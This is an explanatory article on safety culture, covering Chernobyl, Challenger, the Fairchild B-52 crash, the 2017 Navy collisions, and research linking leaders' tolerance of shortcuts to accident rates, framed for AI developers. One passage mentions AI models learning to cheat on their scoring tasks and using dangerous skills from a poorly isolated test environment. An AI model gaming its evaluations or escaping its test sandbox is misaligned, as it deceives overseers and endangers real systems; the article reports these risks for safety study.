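# Safety culture at AI developers: leaders' tolerance of shortcuts and the authority of safety staff

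## What safety culture means and where the idea came from

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's decisions. Nuclear power experts coined the term after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. It has since spread to aviation, chemicals, health care and, more recently, the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. People use it to explain why two organisations with the same equipment and similar rules have different accident records. Part of the explanation is usually how far leaders let staff bend the safety rules and how much say safety officers have when they object.

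### From Chernobyl to a definition

On 26 April 1986, the reactor at unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine was destroyed during a turbogenerator test. Four months later, Soviet scientists gave their account of the accident in Vienna at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear technology. The agency's advisory group of nuclear safety experts, INSAG, wrote the summary report. The term "safety culture" first appeared in that report, as a name for the regime that should prevail at a nuclear plant.

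The term "safety culture" became popular well before it had a settled meaning. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG conceded that there was still no consensus and defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, which the ICRP's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces in a glossary for radiation protection, extends beyond nuclear plants to any issue of "protection and safety".

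INSAG knew this description was lofty and expected people in the industry to respond that they already did all of it. Much of the 1991 document therefore covers things an outsider could check, such as whether the written policy puts safety above production and project schedules when they conflict, whether managers' rewards and sanctions support that priority, and whether a large operator has an independent internal unit that scrutinises safety practice and reports to senior management.

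In 1986 the Soviet delegation blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators, and INSAG found this account plausible. By 1992 it had seen reports from two Soviet committees, and in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) it placed more weight on the reactor's design. Because of a flaw in the control rods, inserting them to shut the reactor down could at first increase the reaction in the lower part of the core. Some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. INSAG still thought the operators' critical decisions were ill judged, and it still traced the accident to "deficient safety culture", but it now saw that deficiency throughout the Soviet nuclear system, including among designers and regulators.

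INSAG's verdict may well be right, but INSAG reached it knowing that the reactor had exploded, and a determined investigator can find a poor culture behind almost any disaster. To test whether culture causes accidents, researchers have to measure culture separately from the accidents, and preferably before they happen.

The 1991 definition doesn't help much with that, because it describes an ideal that a plant either has or lacks. A neutral sense is more useful to researchers. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter of advice to the US aviation regulator, reduces the term to the priority an organisation gives to safety. Every organisation gives safety some priority, high or low, and has other goals that compete with it; as the chapter notes, an airline can be perfectly safe only by not operating.

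### Three layers of culture, and the one that surveys reach

How much priority an organisation actually gives safety is hard to find out, because its staff may be unable to say. The National Academies explain this using the work of the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided culture into three layers. The surface layer is visible practices, or "artifacts", such as how staff talk to each other, how they get ahead and what managers punish. The middle layer is stated values, such as those in mission statements and written policies. The deepest layer is underlying assumptions, which people have absorbed from how the organisation handled past troubles and rarely put into words.

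Suppose a company's policy lets any engineer delay a product launch on safety grounds, and the company has a form for doing so. The policy is a stated value, and the form is a visible practice. But nobody fills in the form, because everyone assumes that launch dates do not move. Shared assumptions like this one override the policy and are the last layer of a culture to change, so a new policy document is weak evidence that anything else has changed. Better evidence comes from what leaders reward, punish and ignore, which shows their enacted priority as opposed to the one they announce.

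Six years before Chernobyl, the psychologist Dov Zohar built a 40-item questionnaire asking workers how much safe conduct seemed to count at their workplace, and tried it in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Workers in the same company tended to agree with one another. Companies with higher scores also had safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective, and workers' perceptions of management were among the strongest influences on the score. The study compared scores with inspectors' judgements rather than accident counts, so it left open whether companies with higher scores had fewer accidents. It did show that a questionnaire could measure a real characteristic of a company as a whole.

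Zohar called this safety climate. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, describe it as the perceptions that staff share about safety policies, procedures and practices, and describe a survey of it as a snapshot. One worker's opinion is part of the climate only if the group shares it. Technicians reporting in March that their manager would halt production over a faulty valve is an example of climate. An example of culture is new recruits learning within a year, without being told, that production comes first.

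Researchers do not consistently distinguish safety culture from safety climate. Griffin and Curcuruto complain that numerous studies of "safety culture" use surveys that measure climate, while Payne et al. (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, use "climate" for what they say most safety specialists call culture. A study's label is therefore a poor guide to which of the two it examined. Researchers are studying climate when they ask people for their perceptions at one moment, and culture when they spend long enough inside the organisation to learn what its members take for granted.

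### Shortcuts, near misses and process accidents

The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates errors, which are unintended, from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, a guide by the HSA, the Irish regulator, gives the example of a technician who moves a switch up instead of down, which is a type of error called a slip. If the technician skips the check on the switch because the shift ends in ten minutes, that is a violation, or a shortcut. Violations need not be malicious. Most people who take shortcuts are presumably trying to get the job done, and their managers may be pleased that they did. Shortcuts are a question of leadership in a way that slips are not, because a manager can let one pass, praise the time it saved, or set a schedule that leaves no other way to finish.

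Whether an act counts as a shortcut depends on the rules in force, so an organisation with few rules will record few shortcuts, however recklessly it behaves. In 1986 INSAG treated running the Chernobyl reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat as a breach of the rules. The IAEA later reported that no such prohibition had existed, although it should have. The crew did change the plan on the spot and start the test at 200 megawatts, well below the level in the test procedure. This was a serious violation of that procedure but did not violate the plant's general rules.

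A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, whereas an incident in the ordinary sense has done some damage. In 1983 the flaw in the control rods was discovered at Ignalina, another Soviet plant with the same family of reactors as Chernobyl, where it did no harm. Nobody corrected the rods or checked whether other plants had heard about the flaw. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had been an earlier warning, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know its nature or causes.

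Safety researchers value near misses because disasters are too rare to learn much from, and because a near miss does no harm and takes only the effort of reporting it. Reporting can be hard for people who would have to admit taking a shortcut. The National Academies therefore strongly emphasize that staff should feel free to speak up even when they have broken a procedure.

The last distinction, between personal safety and process safety, comes from the chemical industry. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents in a hazardous system. In the chemical industry, Payne et al. explain, it concerns the activities that use and store dangerous chemicals. A worker who falls off a ladder at a chemical plant has suffered a personal injury, while the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, was a process accident. A company can be good at preventing one and bad at preventing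 the other, because measures that prevent falls, such as handrails, do not prevent gas leaks. Programmers are rarely injured at work, whatever their managers think about safety, and the accidents people fear from AI developers are large ones like Bhopal. Research that links safety climate to personal injuries is therefore only indirectly relevant to AI developers.

### The habits of organisations that rarely fail

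One branch of the field began in the mid-1980s, when Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, soon joined by the psychologist Karl Weick, looked for operations that would be expected to fail often but seldom did. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they studied the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Researchers now use the term high-reliability organisations for those that run a hazardous operation for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected.

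In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five habits, which the computer scientist Dietterich (2018) explains in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. The first is preoccupation with failure, which means that people study every known failure and near miss, and treat a period without any as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. The second is reluctance to simplify interpretations, so people with different training examine an odd event and argue over what it means. The third is sensitivity to operations, which means that a small group always knows what the system is doing. The fourth is commitment to resilience, which means practising for surprises, including ones for which no procedure exists.

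The fifth habit is called under-specification of structures, though the AHRQ, a US health agency, lists it as deference to frontline expertise. Decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, whatever their rank, and in Dietterich's account anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. Stop authority is the power to halt an activity without first getting the consent of the people who run it, and in these organisations people other than safety officers also have it.

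The five habits are best read as hypotheses based on close observation, and the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. The Berkeley team picked organisations that already seemed reliable, and Roberts acknowledges that most later work in the field has done the same. Without a comparison group of accident-prone carriers and power plants, nobody can tell whether the habits prevent accidents or whether plenty of unreliable organisations have them too. Some scholars, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, also doubt that any organisation can avoid accidents forever once its technology is complex enough.

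### What can go wrong at an AI developer

An AI developer's work has four stages at which things can go wrong. In training, the company adjusts a model using data and feedback, and the model may pick up unwanted abilities or habits, such as cheating on the tasks used to score it. In testing, staff check the model for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers. A poor test may miss these skills, and a poorly isolated test environment may let the model use them on somebody's real system. In internal use, employees use the model on the company's own code and research, often with wide access and before any outsider has seen it. After release, anyone can use it, including criminals. To manage these risks, the leading companies have each published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible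 Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own rules and can change them. The rules typically have an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must put stronger protections in place before releasing it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the industry pays too much attention to the model and too little to everything around it. According to the paper, accidents can happen even when every component works to specification, because the danger comes from how people, incentives and machines interact. Good scores on a safety benchmark therefore cannot establish that a system is safe. The paper counts review and approval processes, and the incentives of the staff who run them, as parts of the AI system.

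The model's abilities still matter, since they determine how much damage a lapse can do. But a capability threshold only works if somebody runs the test properly, reports an awkward result and holds back a launch that the rest of the company is waiting for. Whether people do this depends on whether anyone can overrule them and on which shortcuts their leaders tolerate.

Two claims about safety culture need testing. The first is that leaders who tolerate shortcuts raise the incident rate (the number of defined harmful or hazardous events per unit of activity or time), because staff learn which rules they may ignore and keep ignoring them until an incident results. The second is that the rate falls when safety staff, whose main job is to find, assess or limit risk, have more authority, because they can prevent more accidents if they can see the work, get senior leaders to listen and stop the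 work if necessary.

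## How a leader's tolerance of shortcuts spreads through an organisation

Tolerated shortcuts usually start small. Suppose a chemical plant requires a four-hour pressure test before a unit restarts after repairs. One night the repairs run late, and a technician stops the test after an hour. The unit restarts without trouble, and the plant manager, who knows roughly what happened, thanks the crew for making up the time. The crew concludes that it can shorten the test when the schedule is tight. A few months later the test normally lasts one hour, and the next time repairs run late, someone tries half an hour.

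Tolerance of shortcuts can spread in this way without anyone wanting an unsafe plant. Researchers have studied most of the steps, but usually one at a time and in different industries. The evidence that the whole sequence happens inside a single organisation comes mainly from accident investigations, such as INSAG's into Chernobyl, in which the investigators already knew that an accident had followed.

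### Why people bend rules

Most rule-breaking at work begins with conflicting demands. *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?*, a study based on 55 interviews at two high-tech companies, describes staff whose secrecy rules clashed with their employers' other expectations. The rules got in the way of their work, cut them off from colleagues whose knowledge they needed, or threatened their sense of who they were. Some ignored the rules, and others bent them.

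In *Bending the Rules*, Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, and his colleagues found that oil and gas workers were more likely to break rules if they expected to have to bend them to get the job done, or felt skilled enough to manage without the procedure, which the researchers called powerfulness. Workers also broke rules more when they saw a quicker or better way, or when poor planning left them solving problems as they came up. Powerfulness may be mostly a matter of temperament and experience, but managers make the plans and strongly influence what workers expect. The link between these factors and rule-breaking is probably weaker than it looks, because the workers reported both their attitudes and their violations themselves, and someone who admits to breaking rules has a reason to add that the job required it.

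### How staff learn what a leader wants

*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) argues that staff learn how much safety matters from how managers repeatedly settle conflicts between safety and speed. They cannot learn much from any single policy or procedure, because a workplace has many and some contradict each other. If managers repeatedly ignore safety problems, or attend to them only when production allows, workers infer that safety has a low priority and that speed is more likely to be rewarded. This inferred ranking is the enacted priority.

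On this theory, one lapse by a manager matters little, because workers look for a clear and stable pattern. Zohar and Luria had tested part of the idea in army field units a year earlier. Units had a higher safety climate when supervisors more often chose safety over the mission in cases where the two conflicted, and soldiers agreed more closely about that climate when those choices were more consistent. A reliably lax leader therefore teaches people that shortcuts are acceptable, while one who is strict in January and lax in March leaves them unsure.

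Tolerance at the top mostly reaches workers through their immediate supervisors. A chief executive's rewards, such as pay rises and annual reviews, are slow and uncertain, whereas a supervisor hands out praise, criticism and good shifts every day. Zohar and Luria found that company-wide climate affected safe behaviour only through the climate of the work group. They also found differences between groups in the same company, because supervisors have some discretion over how to apply the rules. For example, one supervisor may tell workers to disregard certain procedures whenever production falls behind, while another does not. Supervisors can therefore protect a team from a careless company to some extent, or undermine a good company policy.

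Leaders can also spread safe habits by example. Halbesleben, Leroy and Dierynck argue that when leaders' actions match the safety values they profess, staff get a clear message that safety comes before competing work. Owen's *Safety Culture and Readiness* describes two US Air Force leaders, one who put flying first and one who put safety first. In the first leader's fighter squadron, only four of 24 jets were fit to fly one day, and 22 flights were planned. The supervisor on duty recommended cancelling so that the mechanics could catch up, but the director of operations replied, "fly what we got". The squadron managed six flights, and maintenance was still struggling at the end of the day. Fifteen years later, the commander of another squadron had six jets fit to fly and 32 maintenance staff away. He cancelled the next morning's flying and wrote to everyone explaining why. In Owen's account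 neither squadron had an accident, and the first director may not have broken any rule, but the mechanics in the two squadrons presumably learned different lessons about what to do the next time a jet was not quite ready.

Staff can learn as much from a leader's silence as from an order, provided they know the leader saw what happened. If the manager hears about the short pressure test and says nothing, the crew learns that the manager does not mind, whereas if the manager never hears about it, the crew learns only that it can get away with one.

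### Normalisation of deviance and the Challenger O-rings

Staff learn from the leader's reaction to a shortcut, and also from seeing that nothing went wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept departures from the rules as normal when they cause no visible harm. As The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* summarises her idea, people grow so used to a deviation that they stop seeing it as one, and in effect the rule ceases to exist.

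Vaughan's evidence came from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. Seals from earlier flights had come back eroded, which the design did not allow for. Engineers and managers studied the damage, decided that the seals still had an adequate safety margin, and continued the flights. They then judged further damage on later flights against what they had already accepted.

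The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, thought this reasoning was backwards. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, quotes his complaint that the "success of these flights is taken as evidence of safety". He saw the erosion as a warning that the equipment was not working as designed and might deviate further next time. He also observed that people subtly altered the safety criteria to keep launches on time, often with arguments that sounded logical. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA managers pushed back until Thiokol's managers approved the launch.

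The shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger's last launch were weak evidence that it was safe. According to the same essay, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and the engineers put it at 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, 2 of 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5, ended in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. A run of 24 successes was almost certain if the managers were right, but it still had about a 70% chance if the true risk was 1 in 67.5. Most shortcuts are even harder to judge from experience, because the accidents they might cause are rarer and nobody counts how often people take them.

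In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's own procedures for accepting risk and came to treat damage to the seals as normal. Vaughan did not think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. This makes Challenger an awkward example of tolerated shortcuts in the strict sense, but a more worrying case, because it suggests that a company could punish every violation and still drift into danger if the people who interpret the warning signs also need the launch to go ahead.

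### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

Vaughan explains how a group gets used to one kind of deviation. In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account of why deviations tend to go in the same direction. He pictured work as taking place inside a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the work costs so much that the organisation goes broke; past the second, it takes more effort than the staff can cope with; and past the third, it is no longer safe. Managers push the work away from the first boundary by asking for more output at lower cost, and workers move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both movements bring the work closer to the third boundary.

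People can feel the first two boundaries every day, in budgets and in tiredness. They usually cannot see the third, and safety engineering makes it harder to see. A hazardous plant has several layers of protection, so when somebody skips one check, the others normally catch the problem. The person who skipped it saves time immediately and sees no harm. Several groups may each weaken a different layer without knowing what the others have done. Eventually an ordinary mistake gets past all the layers. Investigators then tend to blame whoever made it, although on Rasmussen's view somebody else would have caused an accident sooner or later.

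Kroll and colleagues connect this pattern, which the safety scholar Sidney Dekker calls drift towards failure, to how little organisations value maintenance. Their idea of maintenance includes both repairing machinery and the dull discipline of following procedures that seem unnecessary, especially when those procedures have been working.

The theory of drift is persuasive but hard to test, because organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves seldom get an inquiry. Investigators can check one of its predictions, that departures from procedure grew over time and people who knew about them let them pass. Two military cases have records detailed enough for this check.

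### A pilot whom nobody grounded

On 24 June 1994 a B-52 bomber crashed at Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State while practising for an air show. The pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Arthur "Bud" Holland, flew a tight turn around the control tower at about 250 feet and banked past 90 degrees. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground, killing all four officers on board. Holland was the wing's chief of standardisation and evaluation, so he was responsible for enforcing its flying standards.

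*Darker Shades of Blue* (Kern, 1995) reconstructs the events of the previous three years from 49 witnesses' testimony and 11 further interviews.

| Occasion | What Holland did | What senior officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Air show, May 1991 | Exceeded the aircraft's bank and pitch limits and flew over the crowd | Watched; no record of any action |
| Squadron ceremony, July 1991 | Flew past at an estimated 100 to 200 feet, with steep turns and climbs | Perhaps gave a spoken reprimand |
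| Air show, May 1992 | Climbed at an estimated 60 degrees or more | The incoming operations chief threatened to ground Holland, but kept no record |
| Pacific mission, April 1993 | Flew a prohibited close formation and let a crew member film from the bomb bay | Took no action, although a video existed |
| Air show, August 1993 | Climbed at up to an estimated 80 degrees | Took no action |
| Bombing range, March 1994 | Crossed a ridge at under 30 feet, where the minimum was 500 | Declined to ground Holland; gave an unrecorded reprimand |
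| Air show practice, 17 June 1994 | Exceeded limits that the wing commander had set two days earlier | The operations chief called the flight "very safe" |

Between 1991 and 1994, Holland's wing had four commanders and three chiefs of operations. Because nobody wrote the reprimands down, each new chief treated the next violation as if it were the first. By 1993 the wing commander relied on the operations chief to keep the air show within the rules, and the chief relied on Holland to do it.

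Other pilots noticed that the wing's leaders tolerated Holland's flying. One told Kern that after the 1991 air show the leaders had "already given him a license to steal", so there seemed no point in complaining. At least two younger pilots copied his manoeuvres. One tried the steep climb at a show in Canada and let the speed fall to about 70 knots, too slow to keep a B-52 flying. The other made a steep, low turn at Roswell, New Mexico, where the site commander recognised the violation at once and grounded the pilot. That response makes it hard to believe that the rules were too obscure for Holland's superiors to enforce.

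Tolerance spread at Fairchild less because people imitated Holland than because they came to believe it was useless to report anything. Most people there did not start flying like Holland, and several refused to fly with him at all. At the bombing range, the co-pilot had to pull back on the controls to clear the ridge, and then reported the flight to the squadron. The squadron's commander, Mark McGeehan, asked the operations chief, Colonel William Pellerin, to ground Holland. Pellerin heard Holland's side and refused, without watching the video of the flight or telling the wing commander. McGeehan then decided that none of his crews would fly with Holland unless he himself was also on board, and so he died in the crash.

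Kern reconstructed events after the crash, and witnesses contradicted each other about who had known of the 1993 video. But Holland broke the limits at public displays in front of the wing's most senior officers, and this central fact does not depend on anyone's memory. Ericson notes in an Air University paper that the Air Force later court-martialled Pellerin. Holland was an extreme case, and a single case cannot show how often this kind of tolerance ends in a crash.

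### How expired certificates became routine

The US Navy's accidents of 2017 involved no such villain. Between January and August, in the western Pacific, the cruiser Antietam ran aground, and the cruiser Lake Champlain and the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with other vessels. The two destroyer collisions killed 17 sailors. Three of the four ships were based in Japan.

A Navy crew has to earn a certification in each type of task, such as seamanship or air defence, and renew it regularly. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), testimony to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that the share of expired warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan rose from 7% in January 2015 to 37% by June 2017. More than two-thirds of those expired by June 2017 had been out of date for at least five months. CNN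 (2017), drawing on GAO's work, reported that eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired certifications in seamanship.

Crews on cruisers and destroyers based in Japan could hardly have kept up with their training. Their planned schedules set aside no time for it, compared with 26% for ships based in the United States, so they trained in whatever gaps they could find. The GAO recommended a sustainable schedule in May 2015. The Defense Department agreed and reported that year that it had drawn one up, but the Pacific Fleet was still reviewing it in August 2017. In practice, the Navy put keeping ships at sea ahead of its declared priority of fully trained crews.

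To operate with a lapsed certification, a Navy ship needed a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, which was supposed to set out the danger, the precautions that would reduce it and a date for correcting the problem. According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one of these plans. The plans had become an "administrative acknowledgement" that a certification had expired, with no real assessment of the risk, but commanders still relied on them when they sent ships out.

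The reviewers' explanation is close to Vaughan's. The ships had been completing their missions, which "reinforced the rightness of trusting past decisions". The number of accidents had been falling slowly before 2017, which gave leaders a false sense of security. In 2013 a safety briefing told senior officers that there was no apparent link between missed training and accidents, a conclusion the reviewers attributed to poor analysis. Crews in Japan believed their captains could not refuse a mission, whatever its effect on the ship. Small departures from procedure had also become habits on board. Some of Lake Champlain's watch team believed they were keeping a log of nearby vessels, but nobody had kept one for several days before the collision.

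If nearly every ship in Japan had expired certificates, these alone cannot explain why some ships had accidents and others did not. The figures for individual ships are also in dispute. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reported that Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and McCain six of ten, and that the Navy objected to these findings. The Navy's reviewers found that all four ships were certified in navigation.

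The Navy's standards had slipped in the tests themselves as well as in how often crews took them, so even a fully certified ship might not have been safe. The navigation exercises did not test whether the bridge team could work with the team below that tracked other vessels, and the assessors relied heavily on checklists. When they examined Fitzgerald in February 2017, four months before its collision, they handwrote comments about poor communication from the bridge in most of the exercises, but none of these comments appeared in the report's summary.

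Brown (2020), the admiral then commanding the Navy's surface forces, told Congress that the service had broken the "normalization of deviation" of 2017. Brown was describing the Navy's own changes, so this is weak evidence that the habit had ended.

### When the rule is the problem

It would be a problem for leaders to enforce every rule every time, because some rules are wrong and some sets of rules are impossible to obey. Busby and Iszatt-White, in *Rationalizing Violation*, describe researchers as sharply divided over whether breaking safety rules is a dangerous disorder or a reasonable way of getting by.

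Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed this dispute in 2013 and traced it to two ideas of what a rule is. In the first, rules are limits. Experts work out the safe method in advance, staff follow it, and any departure is a fault to correct. In the second, rules are guides that skilled people have to adapt, because no author can foresee every situation, and much of their skill is knowing when to do so. Zohar and Luria similarly say that procedures rarely cover everything that comes up.

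Both views seem right about some rules. The B-52's bank limit should be a strict limit, because a pilot who exceeds it near the ground may have no time to recover and cannot discover the safe margin by experiment. The order in which a mechanic inspects an engine may be better as a guide. Managers create risk when they treat strict limits as optional. They also create risk when they enforce every rule strictly, because staff who routinely break pointless rules may not notice when they break an important one. Hale and Borys concluded that organisations should keep checking how their rules work in practice and change the bad ones.

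The strongest evidence against relying on strictness alone comes from the US Army. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College, describes officers who routinely certified that they had met requirements when they had not. An earlier Army study had found that company commanders were required to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. No commander could do it all, but the Army expected reports of full compliance, so officers signed the forms and told themselves they were not really lying. Wong and Gerras found that many had become numb to the dishonesty and used euphemisms for it, such as "checking the box". Their superiors often knew the reports were unreliable because they had once written similar ones themselves.

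Wong and Gerras relied on officers' accounts, so they could not measure how often reports were false, and they did not connect false reports to accidents. But 297 days of required training cannot fit into 256 available days, and an organisation that demands the impossible and punishes anyone who admits falling short should expect false reports. It then loses the information it needs to find its real dangers. When a shortcut is tolerated, at least some people know they are breaking a rule, but a false certificate leads everyone further up to believe the work was done.

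Something similar could easily have happened in the Pacific. A Navy ship could face as many as 238 inspections, certifications and assistance visits in three years, and the reviewers thought these took up training time without giving captains an accurate picture of their crews. If admirals had punished captains for expired certifications without giving them time to train, crews would probably have earned more certificates without improving their seamanship.

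This objection doesn't apply to Holland's commanders. No mission required a bomber to bank steeply over a crowd, and no other rule conflicted with the one against it, so they needed only to enforce that rule. But the Navy's leaders needed to send ships on fewer missions, or find more ships, before enforcement would help. Before deciding how to respond to a violation, a leader therefore has to find out whether the person could have followed the rule and still done the job on time.

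### Telling a managed exception from a tolerated shortcut

No set of rules fits every case, so a sensible organisation allows exceptions but does not let them become habits. Unlike a tolerated shortcut, a managed exception has a record, a justification, an end date, and a review by someone who does not stand to gain from it. Each of these conditions hinders a different part of the process by which shortcuts spread.

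The record stops people from forgetting. If Holland's first commanders had put their reprimands on file, the officer who took over operations in 1992 would have known that spoken warnings had already failed. A record also lets an organisation count its exceptions. A single ship with an expired certificate may have had bad luck with its schedule, but if nearly every ship has an expired certificate, the rule or the workload has to change.

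Anyone justifying an exception has to state what will protect people while the rule is suspended. Being behind schedule may be why they want the exception, but it doesn't make the exception safe. The Navy's plans were meant to include precautions such as extra supervision or temporary specialists, but they mostly listed the missed training and the date when the crew hoped to catch up.

An end date prevents an exception from becoming the new starting point. When the date passes, the organisation has to return to the original rule or make a fresh decision, and it should compare the situation with the rule as written, not with last month's exception. NASA's engineers and managers made the mistake of judging new O-ring damage against damage they had already accepted. If the rule proves mistaken, the organisation should rewrite it openly for everybody.

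Independent review is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the people who know most about an exception usually also want it. In Japan the same commanders were responsible for getting ships ready and for sending them on missions, so the officers who judged a plan adequate were often the ones who needed the ship. After the collisions the Navy cancelled all of these plans. According to a later U.S. Navy account, a four-star fleet commander must now be told of any operation outside the surface force's guidance. This makes exceptions more embarrassing to request and harder to hide. But fleet commanders also have missions to carry out, so telling them about a risk does not put the decision before an independent officer who can refuse it.

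## Whether leadership and safety climate predict incident rates

To find out how much more often lax organisations have accidents, researchers have to compare leadership, safety climate and accident rates across many organisations, including those where nothing went wrong. Case histories like those of Holland's bomber wing and the Pacific Fleet cannot provide that comparison.

Researchers have tested many times whether safety climate predicts accidents, mostly with questionnaires in places such as factories, hospitals and building sites. Individual studies are often small and contradict each other, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. These report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of −1 between climate scores and accidents would mean that a group's score predicted its accident count perfectly, with more accidents wherever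 the climate was worse, while at 0 the score would be little help in guessing the count.

### Behaviour is easier to predict than accidents

Researchers have used "safety performance" to mean either how safely people behave or how often they get hurt. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled the two outcomes separately. Leadership had a correlation of 0.31 with safe behaviour but only −0.16 with accidents and injuries. Individual workers' views of the safety climate had a correlation of 0.49 with safe behaviour and −0.14 with accidents. The gap was widest for safety knowledge, which had a correlation of 0.61 with behaviour and no clear link with accidents.

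Accidents are harder to predict than behaviour, partly because they depend on luck and on how dangerous the job is. But the figures for behaviour are also probably too high, because in most of these studies workers rated both their managers and their own conduct in the same questionnaire. A worker who wants to make a good impression may report that management cares about safety and claim to always follow the rules, and one who is fed up may be gloomier about both. The two sets of answers will then be correlated even if the managers have no effect on anybody's conduct.

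Christian and colleagues found that safety climate correlated more strongly with accidents taken from medical or official records than with accidents that workers reported themselves. For individual workers, the correlation was −0.20 with recorded accidents and −0.13 with self-reported ones. For work groups, it was −0.42 and −0.21. So the link with accidents does not arise just because the same people answer questions about both climate and accidents.

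Climate also predicts accidents better when researchers average the answers of a whole group, with a correlation of −0.39 across all the group studies. This fits the idea that climate is shared by a group, since averaging removes much of the effect of one person's mood or grudge. The stronger correlation may also arise because most individuals have no accidents in a given year, whereas a group of 30 may have several, so a group's accident count gives researchers more information than an individual's.

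*A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety*, by Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues (2022), covers 194 samples and 104,364 people. Task-oriented leadership mattered most for safety, followed by leadership that looks after relationships. Safety researchers have paid the most attention to leadership that inspires people and promotes change, but this style was not the most important for any of the seven safety measures. Injuries were more likely under passive leaders, who avoid acting until mistakes arise, according to *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (2022), a summary from the Haskayne School of Business at the researchers' university. Lyubykh and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which usually means that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the averages in this field are probably somewhat too high.

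Other reviews also find that leadership matters. Clarke (2013), in *Safety leadership*, found that active transactional leadership, in which leaders monitor people's work and reward or correct them, was important for compliance with rules. Inspiring leadership was mainly linked to voluntary participation in safety. Both outcomes are forms of behaviour, so these findings provide little direct evidence about accidents. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) links senior managers' overconfidence and focus on short-term results to more injuries. Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, found that the most important job demand differed by industry, but that a supportive environment explained the most variation in every industry. That consistency gives mild support for applying these findings to an industry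 that nobody has studied.

### Accidents also change the climate

Suppose a forklift crushes a warehouse worker's foot in March, and in a June survey the staff say that managers neglect safety. The neglect may have caused the accident, or the accident may have led the staff to notice the neglect or to imagine it.

Most researchers in this field have surveyed staff after the injuries they were trying to explain. Beus, Payne and colleagues gathered 53 results in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), and in 42 of them the injuries came before the survey. They treated those 42 as evidence about how injuries affect climate, and analysed them separately from the other 11. For groups, climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later climate, so the relationship was at least as strong when the injuries came first.

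An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke (2006) found the opposite order. Beus and colleagues report that Clarke's correlation was −0.33 when the survey came first and −0.22 when the injuries did. Clarke mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups, which may explain the disagreement. Both meta-analyses found a link between climate and later injuries, and neither gives much reason to think one direction is far stronger than the other.

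| What researchers compared | Source | Evidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and safe behaviour | Christian and colleagues | 9 samples, 3,537 people | 0.31 |
| Leadership and accidents | Christian and colleagues | 7 samples, 1,585 people | −0.16 |
| Individuals' views of climate and accidents | Christian and colleagues | 27 samples, 27,639 people | −0.14 |
| Groups' climate and accidents, in any order | Christian and colleagues | 13 samples, 421 groups | −0.39 |
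| Groups' climate and later injuries | Beus and colleagues | 11 samples, 448 groups | −0.24 |
| Injuries and groups' later climate | Beus and colleagues | 10 samples, 251 groups | −0.29 |

The correlations in the table include a correction for unreliable questionnaires, which makes them slightly larger than those in the raw data.

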